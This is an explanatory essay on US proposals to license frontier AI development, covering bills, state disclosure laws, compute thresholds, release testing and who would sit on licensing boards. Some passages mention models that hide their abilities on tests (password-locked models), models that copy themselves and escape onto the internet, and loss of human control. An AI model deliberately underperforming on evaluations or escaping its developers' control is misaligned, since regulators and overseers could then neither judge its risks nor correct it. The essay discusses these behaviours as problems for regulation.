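# Licensing AI Development: What a License Would Require and Who Would Decide

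## What licensing AI development means and how it came to be proposed

Licensing AI development means making it unlawful to train or release certain AI models without permission from an authority. Company executives, legislators and researchers have proposed it in the United States since 2023, mainly for frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time. They worry that such models could help someone make a biological weapon, break into computer networks, or escape the control of the company that built them. Neither Congress nor any state has enacted a licensing law. The proposals differ over what a company would have to prove and who would judge the proof. The judge could be a government agency, a commission, or a private body that the companies pay for and the government supervises. Most of the people a bad decision could hurt work outside these companies, and whether they would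 have any influence on it depends on how the licensing system is designed.

### The working parts of a license

A license is permission from an authority to do something that is unlawful without it. The authority can refuse the license, attach conditions to it, or withdraw it. For example, the law prohibits driving without a license, and an examiner tests applicants and decides whether they pass. The license may require the driver to wear glasses, and the state can withdraw it for drunk driving. A license differs from a certificate, which is optional, and from registration, which the authority has no power to refuse.

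England's Parliament introduced licenses for alehouses in 1552. According to Tom Wheeler's *Licensing AI is not the answer* (Brookings, 2024), the license shut out everyone who lacked one and made the holder responsible for "abuses and disorders" on the premises. Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US regulator of the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017, opposes licensing AI, largely because shutting out competitors enriches established companies. But he wants every AI provider to have similar responsibilities.

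Four other tools turn up in the same debates. They are easy to confuse with licensing because one law often uses several of them.

| Tool | What the law requires | Can an authority stop the activity beforehand? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Getting permission before starting | Yes, by refusing | Driving a car |
| Registration | Telling an authority about the activity | No | Registering a birth |
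| Disclosure | Publishing information | No | The nutrition label on a cereal box |
| Audit | Letting an outsider check conduct against a standard | Not by itself | An accountant's yearly check of a company's books |
| Liability | Paying for harm afterward | Not usually | Suing the maker of a ladder that breaks |

In practice, licensing differs from disclosure and audits because the agency can refuse permission in advance. An official who reads an alarming disclosure cannot act on it without some further power. The response to an audit's findings depends on who reads the report, but a licensing agency could make a clean audit a condition of keeping the license.

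### Companies, models or engineers

"Licensing AI" is also vague about who or what would need the license. In aviation, an airline needs a certificate to carry passengers, each aircraft design needs its own approval, and the pilot needs a license.

A developer license would resemble the airline's certificate. It would permit an organization to train or release models of a given class, and would presumably depend on the company's security, staff and testing procedures. Model approval would resemble the check on the aircraft design. An authority would review one model and decide whether the company may train or release it. Licensing engineers, the way states license doctors, would make individuals responsible, and they could lose their livelihood for signing off on something unsafe.

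The main proposals would license companies or models, and they often don't distinguish clearly between the two. For example, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for licensing in May 2023, he called for an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and for tests that a model must pass before deployment (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). The licensing framework that two senators published that September was aimed at companies. Nobody at the hearing suggested licensing individual engineers, though much of the evidence on how licensing boards behave comes from the professions. The choice between licensing companies and models also affects outsiders. A company might release a dozen models under one license, whereas model approval would require a new decision each time and give outsiders another chance to object.

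### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Altman was speaking to the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Senator Richard Durbin, who chaired the full committee, said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation.

Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a reactor without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He wanted an AI agency that could issue and revoke licenses, and Altman agreed. When Senator John Kennedy pressed for specifics, Altman proposed the licensing agency, safety standards based on tests for dangerous capabilities (such as whether a model can copy itself and get out onto the internet), and audits by independent experts.

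He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the license was meant for the far more powerful systems he expected later, and that existing models did not need it. He thought the easiest trigger would be a compute threshold, which would require a license for any model trained with more than a set amount of computation. But he preferred a trigger based on what a model can do. His two offhand examples were changing people's beliefs or behavior and helping to create new biological agents.

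Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, also wanted an agency, but one closer to the Food and Drug Administration. A company would have to argue that a product's benefits outweigh its harms, and qualified outside scientists would review that argument before the product reached about 100 million people. The agency would keep monitoring the product after release and could order a recall. Marcus also warned of regulatory capture, a regulator's persistent tendency to serve the industry it regulates at the public's expense. He described it as a rule that looks like action but mostly keeps small companies out.

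IBM was less enthusiastic about licensing than OpenAI. Christina Montgomery, its chief privacy and trust officer, asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. When asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said, "I don't think so." When asked whether building these tools should require a license, she said, "Some of them, potentially, yes." Later, under friendlier questioning from Senator Cory Booker, she accepted that one could imagine a need for a specialized agency. The widely reported request for licensing therefore came from OpenAI, not from the industry as a whole.

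Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said that agencies usually end up under the control of the firms they watch, and he proposed letting injured people sue. Marcus replied that litigation can take a decade or more. The chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, warned the companies that "you guys will run circles around" any new agency that lacks money and scientists of its own.

OpenAI and IBM each had a witness. Marcus spoke as an independent scientist, although he had founded AI companies himself. No consumer group or labor union testified. Blumenthal entered into the printed record documents from eight outside organizations and individuals, including the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a member of the Alphabet Workers Union. Some other interests came up only because senators raised them. Marsha Blackburn asked about Tennessee's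 songwriters, Amy Klobuchar about local newspapers, and Alex Padilla about people who speak languages other than English. Fortune (2023) reported that Altman dined with dozens of lawmakers on the eve of his testimony, and at the hearing Blumenthal thanked OpenAI and IBM for meeting with senators privately. This was the first hearing of a planned series, so its witness list is weak evidence about the whole process, but it does show who got to frame the idea.

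### What became law instead

Three states have since passed disclosure laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 1, 2026, according to the policy group Center Forward (2026). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it should take effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, as Carson reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). According to the accounting firm KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), all three laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic, and reserve the heaviest duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Those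 developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, roughly those that could kill or injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. Only Illinois requires a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028. Congress may override these laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes one House draft that would do so.

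Illinois comes closest to requiring a permit. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement, and the state publishes a list of the companies that have filed. This is still registration rather than a permit, since KPMG lists no state power to reject a filing.

California and New York dropped stronger measures before the laws passed. New York's legislature had voted to forbid the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the ban was removed in negotiations with the governor. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, recounts that both states also removed mandatory outside evaluation from earlier versions of their bills. It finds that the most demanding state bills generally failed, while modest ones resembling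 existing company practice became law. A company that had asked for licensing in 2023 therefore got rules much closer to what the industry was already doing.

There is a respectable case for starting with transparency. John Bailey argues in the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) that mandatory transparency suits a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) makes a related case for SB 53, which has companies design safeguards and publish the evidence because they hold most of the expertise, while government bodies check their claims. Ziosi also expects many governments to want proof of adequate testing before they allow a model's deployment, which would reintroduce a form of approval. Congress may be moving in that direction, since Senate negotiators want the federal government to have the power to block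 unsafe models, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power alone would be weaker than a license, because releasing a model would remain lawful until an official intervened.

### Three ways to represent an interest

A law that sets up a licensing body can give representatives of an interest a voting seat on it. It can give them a right to be heard through hearings, written comments or complaints that the body must receive. Or it can write the interest into the license as a requirement every holder must meet.

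Being heard is the easiest of these to grant. Public Knowledge was heard in 2023 because its letter went into the record, but no senator had to answer it. Under the state laws, Californians can similarly report major safety incidents to the state, as UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* notes, and Illinois must set up its own reporting channel. But both states exempt incident reports from their public records laws, according to KPMG, so a person who files a report cannot look up the companies' reports.

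A vote carries more weight than a letter, but how much more depends on how many public members the board has, meaning members with no material tie to the industry. On a board of nine, a single public member can lose every contested decision eight to one.

A requirement, by contrast, can protect people who had no part in setting it. One example in Brookings is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered doll that giggles when touched. The doll gives off a weak radio signal, so it had to meet FCC standards meant to prevent interference. Those standards protected a neighbor whose radio the doll might have disturbed, even though the neighbor had no seat on the commission and had probably never heard of the rule.

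An AI license could do the same. Suppose it required each developer to show that its model will not help anyone make a pathogen, and suppose the board consisted of nine former AI engineers. Even if they thought the test a nuisance, they would have to apply it to every applicant, including those the public knew nothing about. If they approved one without applying the test, a court or a legislator could point to the specific requirement they had ignored. A named test with a pass mark would leave the engineers far less discretion than a duty to serve "the public interest", which they would have to define themselves.

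License requirements can also weaken over time. Broadcast licenses once carried expectations of diverse voices, competition and fairness, and Wheeler, who ran the agency that issues them, writes that these weakened or disappeared at the industry's urging. A vote or a hearing probably matters most when requirements are being drafted or revised. Altman told the senators in 2023 that the values AI systems follow have to come "very broadly from society," but he did not say who would write them down.

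## What a developer would have to show to get and keep a license

A requirement protects outsiders only from the harms it covers, so it matters what a company would have to prove. Three proposals are detailed enough to compare. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) describes licenses for training and for releasing a model, and suggests an initial set of safety standards. Its 24 authors include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the procedure that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to approve new aircraft designs, and is by far the most detailed. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the advocacy group ControlAI, is the shortest and strictest. It proposes separate licenses for training a model, running a large data center, and building applications on a licensed model.

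### Who needs a license

Suppose a company plans to train a model with 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). It first has to work out whether it needs a license at all. Engineers usually estimate the computation by multiplying parameters by tokens and then by six. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. For this model:

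6 × (4 × 10¹¹ parameters) × (1.5 × 10¹³ tokens) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

ControlAI would require a license to train above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the company would need one. *Certified Safe* sets the threshold at 10²⁶, as do the three state disclosure laws, and under that rule the company could start training without anyone's permission. It would reach the threshold only if it trained the same model on about 42 trillion tokens. Anderljung and colleagues also mention 10²⁶, but only as an example. The website Keep the Future Human sketches a scheme that would halt training runs above 10²⁷ while the government sets up licensing. These thresholds differ by up to a factor of 100, which suggests that nobody has yet tied a number to a particular danger.

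ControlAI's license for data centers and cloud providers has a much lower threshold of 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about a hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips. Those chips would cost $3 million at the $30,000 each that *Certified Safe* quotes, and would need more than three years at full speed to reach even 10²⁵ FLOP. Many universities and ordinary businesses would therefore need this license. License holders would have to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Without these checks, a developer could split a run big enough to need a license between two cloud providers without either noticing.

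Compute has advantages as a licensing trigger. The company knows the figure before it starts, an inspector can check it, and anyone who can afford that much computation can probably afford to comply. But a fixed threshold goes out of date quickly. *Certified Safe* cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, while the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two years. At those rates, a model of fixed ability would need 64 times less computation after four years, and each unit would cost a quarter as much, making the model about 256 times cheaper. That roughly matches the paper's projection that a model costing $150 million in 2024 would cost $1 million by 2028.

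A regulator would want to lower the computing threshold, because dangerous models will need less computation, but also to raise it, because many more people will be able to afford 10²⁶ FLOP. It could set several thresholds, requiring a report at the lowest and full review at the highest.

A fixed compute threshold also gives companies a reason to stop just below it. One developer could train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and publish it, and another could download it and train it past the threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest minimal rules for publishing models trained with a tenth or even a hundredth of the threshold. *Certified Safe* would let the regulator extend licensing to a model slightly below the threshold, or to one with an unusual design.

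### Test scores as a trigger

Basing the license requirement on test scores would avoid some of these problems, because it would cover a small, efficient model that scored well, however little computation went into it. Altman preferred this kind of requirement in 2023, and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has proposed defining frontier models by their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. ControlAI mentions "general intelligence benchmarks" alongside its compute thresholds but doesn't name any.

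Test scores are a poor way to decide whether a company needs permission to train a model, because nobody can test a model before it exists. The company can predict scores from smaller models, but new abilities sometimes appear without warning. A regulator can still use test scores to decide whether the company needs permission to release the model.

Companies would also have a reason to make their models do badly on tests. Researchers have built "password-locked" models that imitate a weaker model until the user types a password. *Certified Safe* compares the problem to the case of Volkswagen, which fitted 11 million vehicles with devices that cut emissions only during laboratory tests. Regulators learned the truth in 2015 when an employee ignored supervisors' instructions and told them. That is a good reason to protect whistleblowers and to be wary of relying on tests.

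Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, a leading model from before 2020 scored 32%, when guessing would score 25%. By 2024 the best model scored 90%, about the same as human experts. After that, scores hardly distinguished the strongest models from one another, and cheaper models would soon match them. This is a problem for a rule meant to require licenses only for the few most capable models. It matters less if the aim is to license every model above a fixed level of danger, because a model that can help make a pathogen does not become safer when many others can do the same.

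Anderljung and colleagues propose combining compute thresholds with capability tests, so that the threshold falls by formula as newer models score higher on standard tests. They also suggest requiring a license only for models likely to outperform the most capable one already shown to be safe. That is difficult to apply when a new model uses less compute but better data, since it is unclear in advance which model will be stronger. They concede that "none of the approaches we describe here seem fully satisfying." The most workable arrangement is probably for the regulator to use compute to decide which applications to review and test results to decide their outcome.

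### Filing before training

If the company raises its plan to 45 trillion tokens, the training run will pass 10²⁶ FLOP and fall under all three schemes. Anderljung and colleagues argue that even an unreleased model should need approval, because thieves can steal it and because companies use new models internally and may never release some of them. They point out that experimental aircraft also need a special certificate before anyone may test them.

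Their training license would require security against theft, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. ControlAI would require a plan for reducing risks that matches the commitments companies made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, including a procedure for shutting down a system that poses unacceptable risk.

The application in *Certified Safe* has five parts. The company describes the model's design and training data, gives a timetable with the exact amount of computation it will use, sets out its safety measures, and shows that its data center can resist thieves of a given skill. In the fifth and most original part, the company must predict how well the model will score at several points during training, with a margin of error, and explain its reasoning.

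The regulator could check the predictions against checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers already save partway through training. The company would test each checkpoint. A score outside the predicted range would be an early warning that the developer does not understand what it is building, and would oblige it to revise its forecast and perhaps tighten security. If the model matched the best in the world a third of the way through training, the regulator could order a pause. A company would have some reason to forecast honestly, because it would have to pay for unnecessary safeguards if it overestimated its model and would risk a pause if it underestimated it.

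### The decision to release

While the model trains, the regulator in *Certified Safe* writes a list of requirements for its release, and the company plans an experiment to meet each one. The FAA's equivalents are very specific. A two-engine airliner must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% from a height of 400 feet after takeoff, and its emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. Unusual designs get extra conditions, and the Airbus A380 had 32 of them. If an AI model turned out to be good at using the web, its developer might have to show that it obeys the files websites use to mark pages as off limits to automated visitors.

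The company runs the tests, and the regulator repeats a sample of them without revealing which. The regulator also has full access to the model's inner workings. If the model passes, the company receives a document stating where and how it may release the model, and any other release is illegal. If the model fails, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release.

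Anderljung and colleagues would have the company assess two things, with outside experts checking the work: whether the model has dangerous capabilities, and whether it reliably does what its users and developers intend. A capability counts as dangerous only if it adds significantly to what people could already do without the model. The result places the model in one of four tiers, which they illustrate with biology:

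| What the assessment finds | Example | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | Release it without further limits |
| No severe risk found, but real uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new ideas | Release it and watch closely, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risks, but some safe uses | An assistant that helps design vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would evade them | Release it with safeguards, such as checking who the users are |
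| Severe risks that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Keep it locked up, and consider deleting it |

ControlAI relies less on gradations and would prohibit systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, can escape the environment their developers assigned them, or improve other AI systems. It would also prohibit any system without a "safety case", a robust argument that the system will not use its dangerous capabilities. These bans would apply even to models below the compute threshold. Read literally, the ban on AI that improves other AI would stop an engineer from using a coding assistant to build a better coding assistant.

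### Keeping and losing the license

The company would still have duties after approval, because users discover things that testers missed. Anderljung and colleagues recommend a lighter risk assessment about every three months and another before each large update. The company should also be able to withdraw the model at short notice. It can do this while the model runs on its own servers, but not after it has published the model's weights, the parameters that anyone can then copy and run. Anderljung and colleagues therefore advise against publishing weights until doing so appears sufficiently safe.

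*Certified Safe* does not set an expiry date for certificates. The company and the regulator would periodically retest the model using the latest techniques for drawing out its abilities. The company would report harmful incidents and near misses, and inspectors would visit its sites. If they found violations, the regulator could fine the company or suspend or revoke its certificate. ControlAI's regulator, under a board that sets the thresholds, could take away licenses, delete a company's AI systems and seek criminal prosecution.

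Less dramatic changes may cause more trouble in practice. Suppose a law firm adapts the licensed model to search contracts. ControlAI would require an application license but grant it automatically if the model's capabilities had not risen significantly. It does not explain how anyone would determine whether they had. Developers also retrain released models to fix faults, and a fix can have side effects. *Certified Safe* would have the developer notify the regulator of such changes and repeat some of the tests while the model stays in use. If the developer changes its model every few weeks, the certificate will soon describe a version that is no longer in use.

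### Can a regulator test for safety?

In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, most of them lawyers and computer scientists at Stanford, doubt that a licensing agency could do all this. They point out that crash tests work because engineers know what cars are for and how they crash. A general-purpose model has no single job, and its developer may learn about many of its uses only after release. That makes it hard to set a pass mark in advance or to decide which updates should require a new license.

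The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a partly encouraging precedent. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, but each had a specific medical purpose. It is also experimenting with letting manufacturers describe future updates in advance, so that one approval covers them. Guha and colleagues question whether this would work for frontier models. Review times could also be a problem, because an AI company's entire lead over its competitors can be as short as ten months. The FDA's median review of a standard drug application took about that long in 2018, down from 2.8 years in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and researchers suspect that the agency saved some of that time by accepting weaker evidence.

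They also worry that licensing may target the wrong thing. Making a pathogen takes a laboratory and materials as well as instructions, so regulating laboratories might do more good. In an appendix, they show that Wikipedia offered pointers similar to those chatbots had given students at MIT. Those chatbots dated from 2023, so the comparison is weak evidence about today's much stronger models. Their point about cost is less dated. Like Wheeler and Marcus, they expect licensing to favor large companies, and Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a summary of the same work, adds that the burden could impede useful safety research by people with few resources.

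More recent critics have raised the measurement problem. AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that if developers with full access to their own models cannot predict their failures, a government certificate provides at most "a false sense of security." Koonin, writing for the Hoover Institution, separates rules on using AI from rules on developing it. He thinks rules on development face a "verification problem", and notes that the knowledge is public, the computing power is for sale, and no one country can control what others build.

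*Certified Safe* concedes much of this. It grades twelve practical challenges and rates five "deep", meaning approval may fail without much more research. Two of the five are writing a complete list of requirements and proving that a model meets them. The FAA can cap the expected number of casualties from a commercial space launch at 0.0001, but nobody can calculate a comparable number for an AI model.

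Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, reply that a regulator could start with broad principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", rather than precise tests, and watch closely how each company tries to follow them. As the regulator hired experts and learned what worked, it could replace the principles with specific rules. This assumes that officials can judge a company's practices before they know enough to write detailed rules, which seems plausible, since it is easier to spot a bad safety plan than to write a good one. The drawback is that vague duties give officials wide discretion when they know least and a company's experts would be well placed to help them decide.

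Other replies avoid certifying the model itself. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain the process of development and release in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues for registering frontier models, so that the government would at least know which ones exist. Guha and colleagues themselves suggest trying "regulatory sandboxes" before any licensing law takes effect. In a sandbox, companies test products under a regulator's supervision.

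The objection is strongest against a certificate that declares a model safe. It is much weaker against a license whose conditions an inspector can check today, such as securing the data center, reporting incidents, and using the amount of computation declared. A failed test can also justify refusing a license, even though a passed one proves little. A regulator does not need a complete theory of AI safety to reject a model that walks a novice through making nerve gas. Anderljung and colleagues made a more limited case for licensing than its opponents sometimes suggest. They thought it justified only for the riskiest activities, where the evidence pointed to large-scale harm and other rules looked inadequate, and in 2023 they considered it potentially excessive for the models of the day.

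### Which harms count

The three schemes concentrate on disasters, though they do not all name the same ones.

| Harm | Anderljung and colleagues | *Certified Safe* | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological or chemical weapons | Yes | Yes, as malicious use | Not by name |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, as malicious use | Only an AI's own access to outside systems |
| Loss of human control | Yes | Yes | Yes, the main concern |
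| Disinformation | Yes | Yes | No |
| Discrimination | No | Yes | No |
| Job losses, privacy, harm to children | No | No | No |

*Certified Safe* has the widest list of requirements. It cites research finding that language models showed covert stereotypes about African Americans more negative than any that experimenters had recorded in people, and suggests that a model meant for the public might have to pass a test for bias. But it leaves the full list to the regulator. The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 leaves even more open. As Guha and colleagues describe it, a license would depend on having programs for managing risk, governing data, testing models and reporting incidents. A company could meet these requirements even if no one had decided which risks it should manage.

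A July 2023 bill from Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham would instead license dominant online platforms, including those offering generative AI. Top executives would have to certify every year that their company protected privacy and was reducing harms such as discrimination and addictive behavior. This requirement covers many of the everyday harms missing from the table. But the license would apply only to companies with enough users and sales, so a small company with a very dangerous model would not need one. Guha and colleagues point out that OpenAI was fairly obscure before it released ChatGPT.

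There is a good case for a narrow list. A regulator with 50 goals will probably do some of them badly, and the goals can conflict. Collecting data on users' race may help a company find discrimination, but it also intrudes on their privacy. Many everyday harms depend on how someone uses a model, and existing agencies know the fields where models are used. The FDA, for example, understands medical devices better than a new AI agency would. Anderljung and colleagues also warn of "regulatory creep", in which officials keep widening their definition of danger until they overburden developers. They would leave other harms to other laws, and they say that addressing those harms should be urgent too.

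One argument for a wider list is that those other laws may never pass. A company that needs permission will take a regulator's request seriously, but people whom no license requirement protects will have to rely on lawsuits, elections or the company's goodwill. The everyday harms are also less speculative, since people already suffer from discrimination, scams and fake pornographic images of themselves, while nobody has yet lost control of a superintelligent machine.

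One sensible approach would be to license against harms that a test of the model could detect and that refusing a license would prevent. Job losses mostly don't meet these criteria, because they depend on what thousands of employers do with many different models. Discrimination partly meets them, since researchers have built tests for biased answers, but a fair model can still end up in an unfair hiring system. Children's safety and privacy both meet them fairly well. A tester could pose as a 12-year-old to see whether a chatbot encourages self-harm, and a regulator could keep the product away from children until it stopped. Testers can also try to make a model reveal personal details from its training data. So the usual defense of a narrow list, that a license should cover only what a regulator can test, does not explain why children's safety and privacy are missing from all three schemes.

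*Certified Safe* offers a useful compromise by letting the requirements depend on who will use the model. A model that only a laboratory's own employees can use would face fewer tests for bias than one open to the public. The paper also suggests asking for public comments when drafting requirements, and cites the US controls on chip exports, where comments on the 2022 rules exposed loopholes that officials addressed a year later. Anderljung and colleagues would include consumer representatives in setting the standards. A parents' group could use either route to propose the test with the 12-year-old, but under both schemes the regulator could leave it out.

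## Government licensing agencies and how their seats would be filled

Whether a parents' group can get a child-safety test added to the license requirements depends on who runs the licensing body. Most of the bills in Congress would put one official in charge, usually in the Commerce or Energy Department. Others would create a five-person commission or a mainly advisory board. Several reserve seats for the AI industry. Only one American proposal reserves seats for public-interest groups, and their members would have no vote on the final decision.

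### Agencies run by one official

The Blumenthal-Hawley framework of 2023 called for an independent oversight body to license developers. It did not specify how many people would run the body or who would choose them. It did call for strict conflict-of-interest rules to prevent regulatory capture and to stop staff from moving back and forth between the regulator and the companies. The body would also have reported on AI's economic effects, including those on employment.

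Two years later the senators chose the Secretary of Energy. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create an evaluation program in the Energy Department and require developers to submit information about a system before deploying it. A company that deployed a system without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Senator Hawley's office (2025) said the program would track concerns about national security, civil liberties and labor protections. The department is well placed to judge threats to national security, because it runs the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons and employs many scientists with security clearances. It knows much less about civil liberties or labor, and the bill gives the program no board on which a union or a civil rights group could sit.

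Most other federal bills would use the Commerce Department. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act*, which Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced in 2024, would have created an AI Safety Review Office there. Senator Hassan's office said the Review Office would address chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber threats, and expected it to work with industry to protect models from misuse.

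The Great American AI Act would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) a permanent legal basis. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the 269-page discussion draft with four colleagues in June 2026. The department would appoint the center's director, according to Roll Call. Instead of licensing developers, CAISI would license auditors, called "independent verification organizations," to check on them, and developers would pay $1 million for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The draft's definitions also tie the acceptable level of risk to a model's expected benefits, so someone would have to decide which benefits count, and a songwriter and a software company might disagree.

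In July, Obernolte followed the draft with a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which has five original cosponsors, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). The Secretary of Commerce would appoint an Under Secretary for AI Security to run the system, and licensed private organizations would again do the assessing. As an outside check, large developers' audit reports would go to the US attorney general and to any state attorney general who opts in, according to the section-by-section summary from Representative Trahan's office (2026). Voters elect most state attorneys general directly. The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, would also report every year on whether the auditors were independent, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the forum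 LessWrong.

Senator Bernie Sanders's September 2026 bill would go much further, permanently banning superintelligent AI and creating a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). A Cabinet department would have more money and standing than an office inside Commerce, but one presidential appointee would still run it.

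### Commissions and boards with votes

In July 2023, Senators Warren and Graham proposed a commission to license dominant platforms. Lenhart (2023), in *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things*, calls their bill the first outline of a federal agency of this kind. The president would appoint five commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with no more than three from one party. The commission's Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms could revoke the license of a platform that repeatedly and flagrantly broke the law, harmed its users, employees or communities, and did nothing to fix the problem. The bill reserves no commission seats for employees or communities.

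Lenhart, a former technology adviser in the House, doubts that one agency could know enough. She writes that online platforms do so many different things that judging their risks takes experts from across the federal government. She adds that the commission's staff would have sweeping access to the platforms, while outside researchers would have no such right. A consumer group could write to the commission, but it would be arguing about evidence that only the staff and the company had seen.

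Senator Michael Bennet of Colorado introduced his Digital Platform Commission Act in 2022 and revised it in 2023 to cover AI explicitly. Its commission would also have five members, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, but it would regulate platforms through rules rather than licenses. Bennet's more original idea was a Code Council, whose 18 members would come from the platforms, public-interest groups, universities, and technical fields such as data science. The council would propose codes of conduct and technical standards, which the commissioners could adopt or reject.

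Writing the first draft gives the council more influence than its lack of a final vote suggests, because the draft often determines what people argue about later. If the council proposed a standard for chatbots that talk to children, commissioners who rejected it would at least have to explain why. But the companies would have their own representatives present while the council wrote the draft.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models. The board would have supervised the state agency that administered the law and approved the agency's regulations, including later changes to the definition of a covered model. Developers would not have needed a license, but they would have had to write a safety plan before training and file a statement of compliance before release.

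The governor would have appointed five of the nine, subject to confirmation by the state Senate:

- a member of the open-source community, which publishes software for anyone to use and change
- a member of the AI industry
- an expert in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- an expert in AI safety
- an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure

The speaker of the Assembly would have chosen two academics with expertise in AI. The Senate Rules Committee would have filled the last two seats, for which the bill required no particular background. Only those two seats would have been open to a union official or consumer advocate without technical training.

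The bill also barred members from having a financial interest in any company the board regulated. An engineer from a small AI company could still have filled the industry seat if she owned no shares in a large one, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. This is a sensible way to get practical knowledge onto a board without seating the firms it regulates, although the engineer might hope to work for one of them later. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, had already removed a planned Frontier Model Division on industry advice. OpenAI still opposed the bill, even though its chief executive had asked Congress for licensing the year before.

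The AI Safety Board in ControlAI's brief would have the strongest powers of all. It would set the license thresholds, decide which capabilities matter, and have the power to order companies to shut down models. A Scientific Advisory Group would inform it about new capabilities and risks. The brief doesn't say how many members either body would have or who would appoint them, and it sets no rules on conflicts of interest. These omissions matter more than they would for a weaker board, because an official who can shut down a company's main product will attract heavy lobbying, and the first people to apply for the job may well be those who know the companies best.

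### Boards that advise

New York has the most literal licensing bill. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced the first version, Assembly Bill A8195, in October 2023, and it never left the Committee on Science and Technology. Its successor for the 2025–2026 session, the *Advanced artificial intelligence licensing act* (A3356), would cover far more than frontier models. Software that recommends drugs, drives vehicles, scores credit or helps a government agency make decisions could need a license.

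New York's Department of State would grant, refuse and revoke the licenses. It could demand source code and logs, and suspend a license immediately in an emergency. License fees would have to cover the whole cost of the licensing system, and each fee would depend partly on the size of the business and the risk it poses.

The Secretary of State would chair a 16-member advisory council to assist the department. Four members would come from the AI industry, two chosen by the governor and one by the leader of each legislative chamber. The other 11 would be state officials, including the attorney general, the superintendent of state police and the commissioners of labor, health and human rights. The bill reserves no seat for a consumer group, a union or anyone else outside government and industry.

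The labor commissioner would arguably speak for workers and the attorney general for consumers. New Yorkers elect the attorney general and the comptroller, so two members would answer directly to voters. Counting the chair, the officials would outnumber the industry's members three to one. But a labor commissioner has a department to run and may send a deputy who has never thought about AI, while the industry's four members would have a strong incentive to read the council's papers.

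The council would comment on every proposed rule and recommend whether each applicant should get a license, so people from four AI companies could advise the state on their competitors' applications. The bill requires the department to keep anyone "with control over the approval" of a license from having an interest in it, but this arguably doesn't cover council members, because their recommendations aren't binding.

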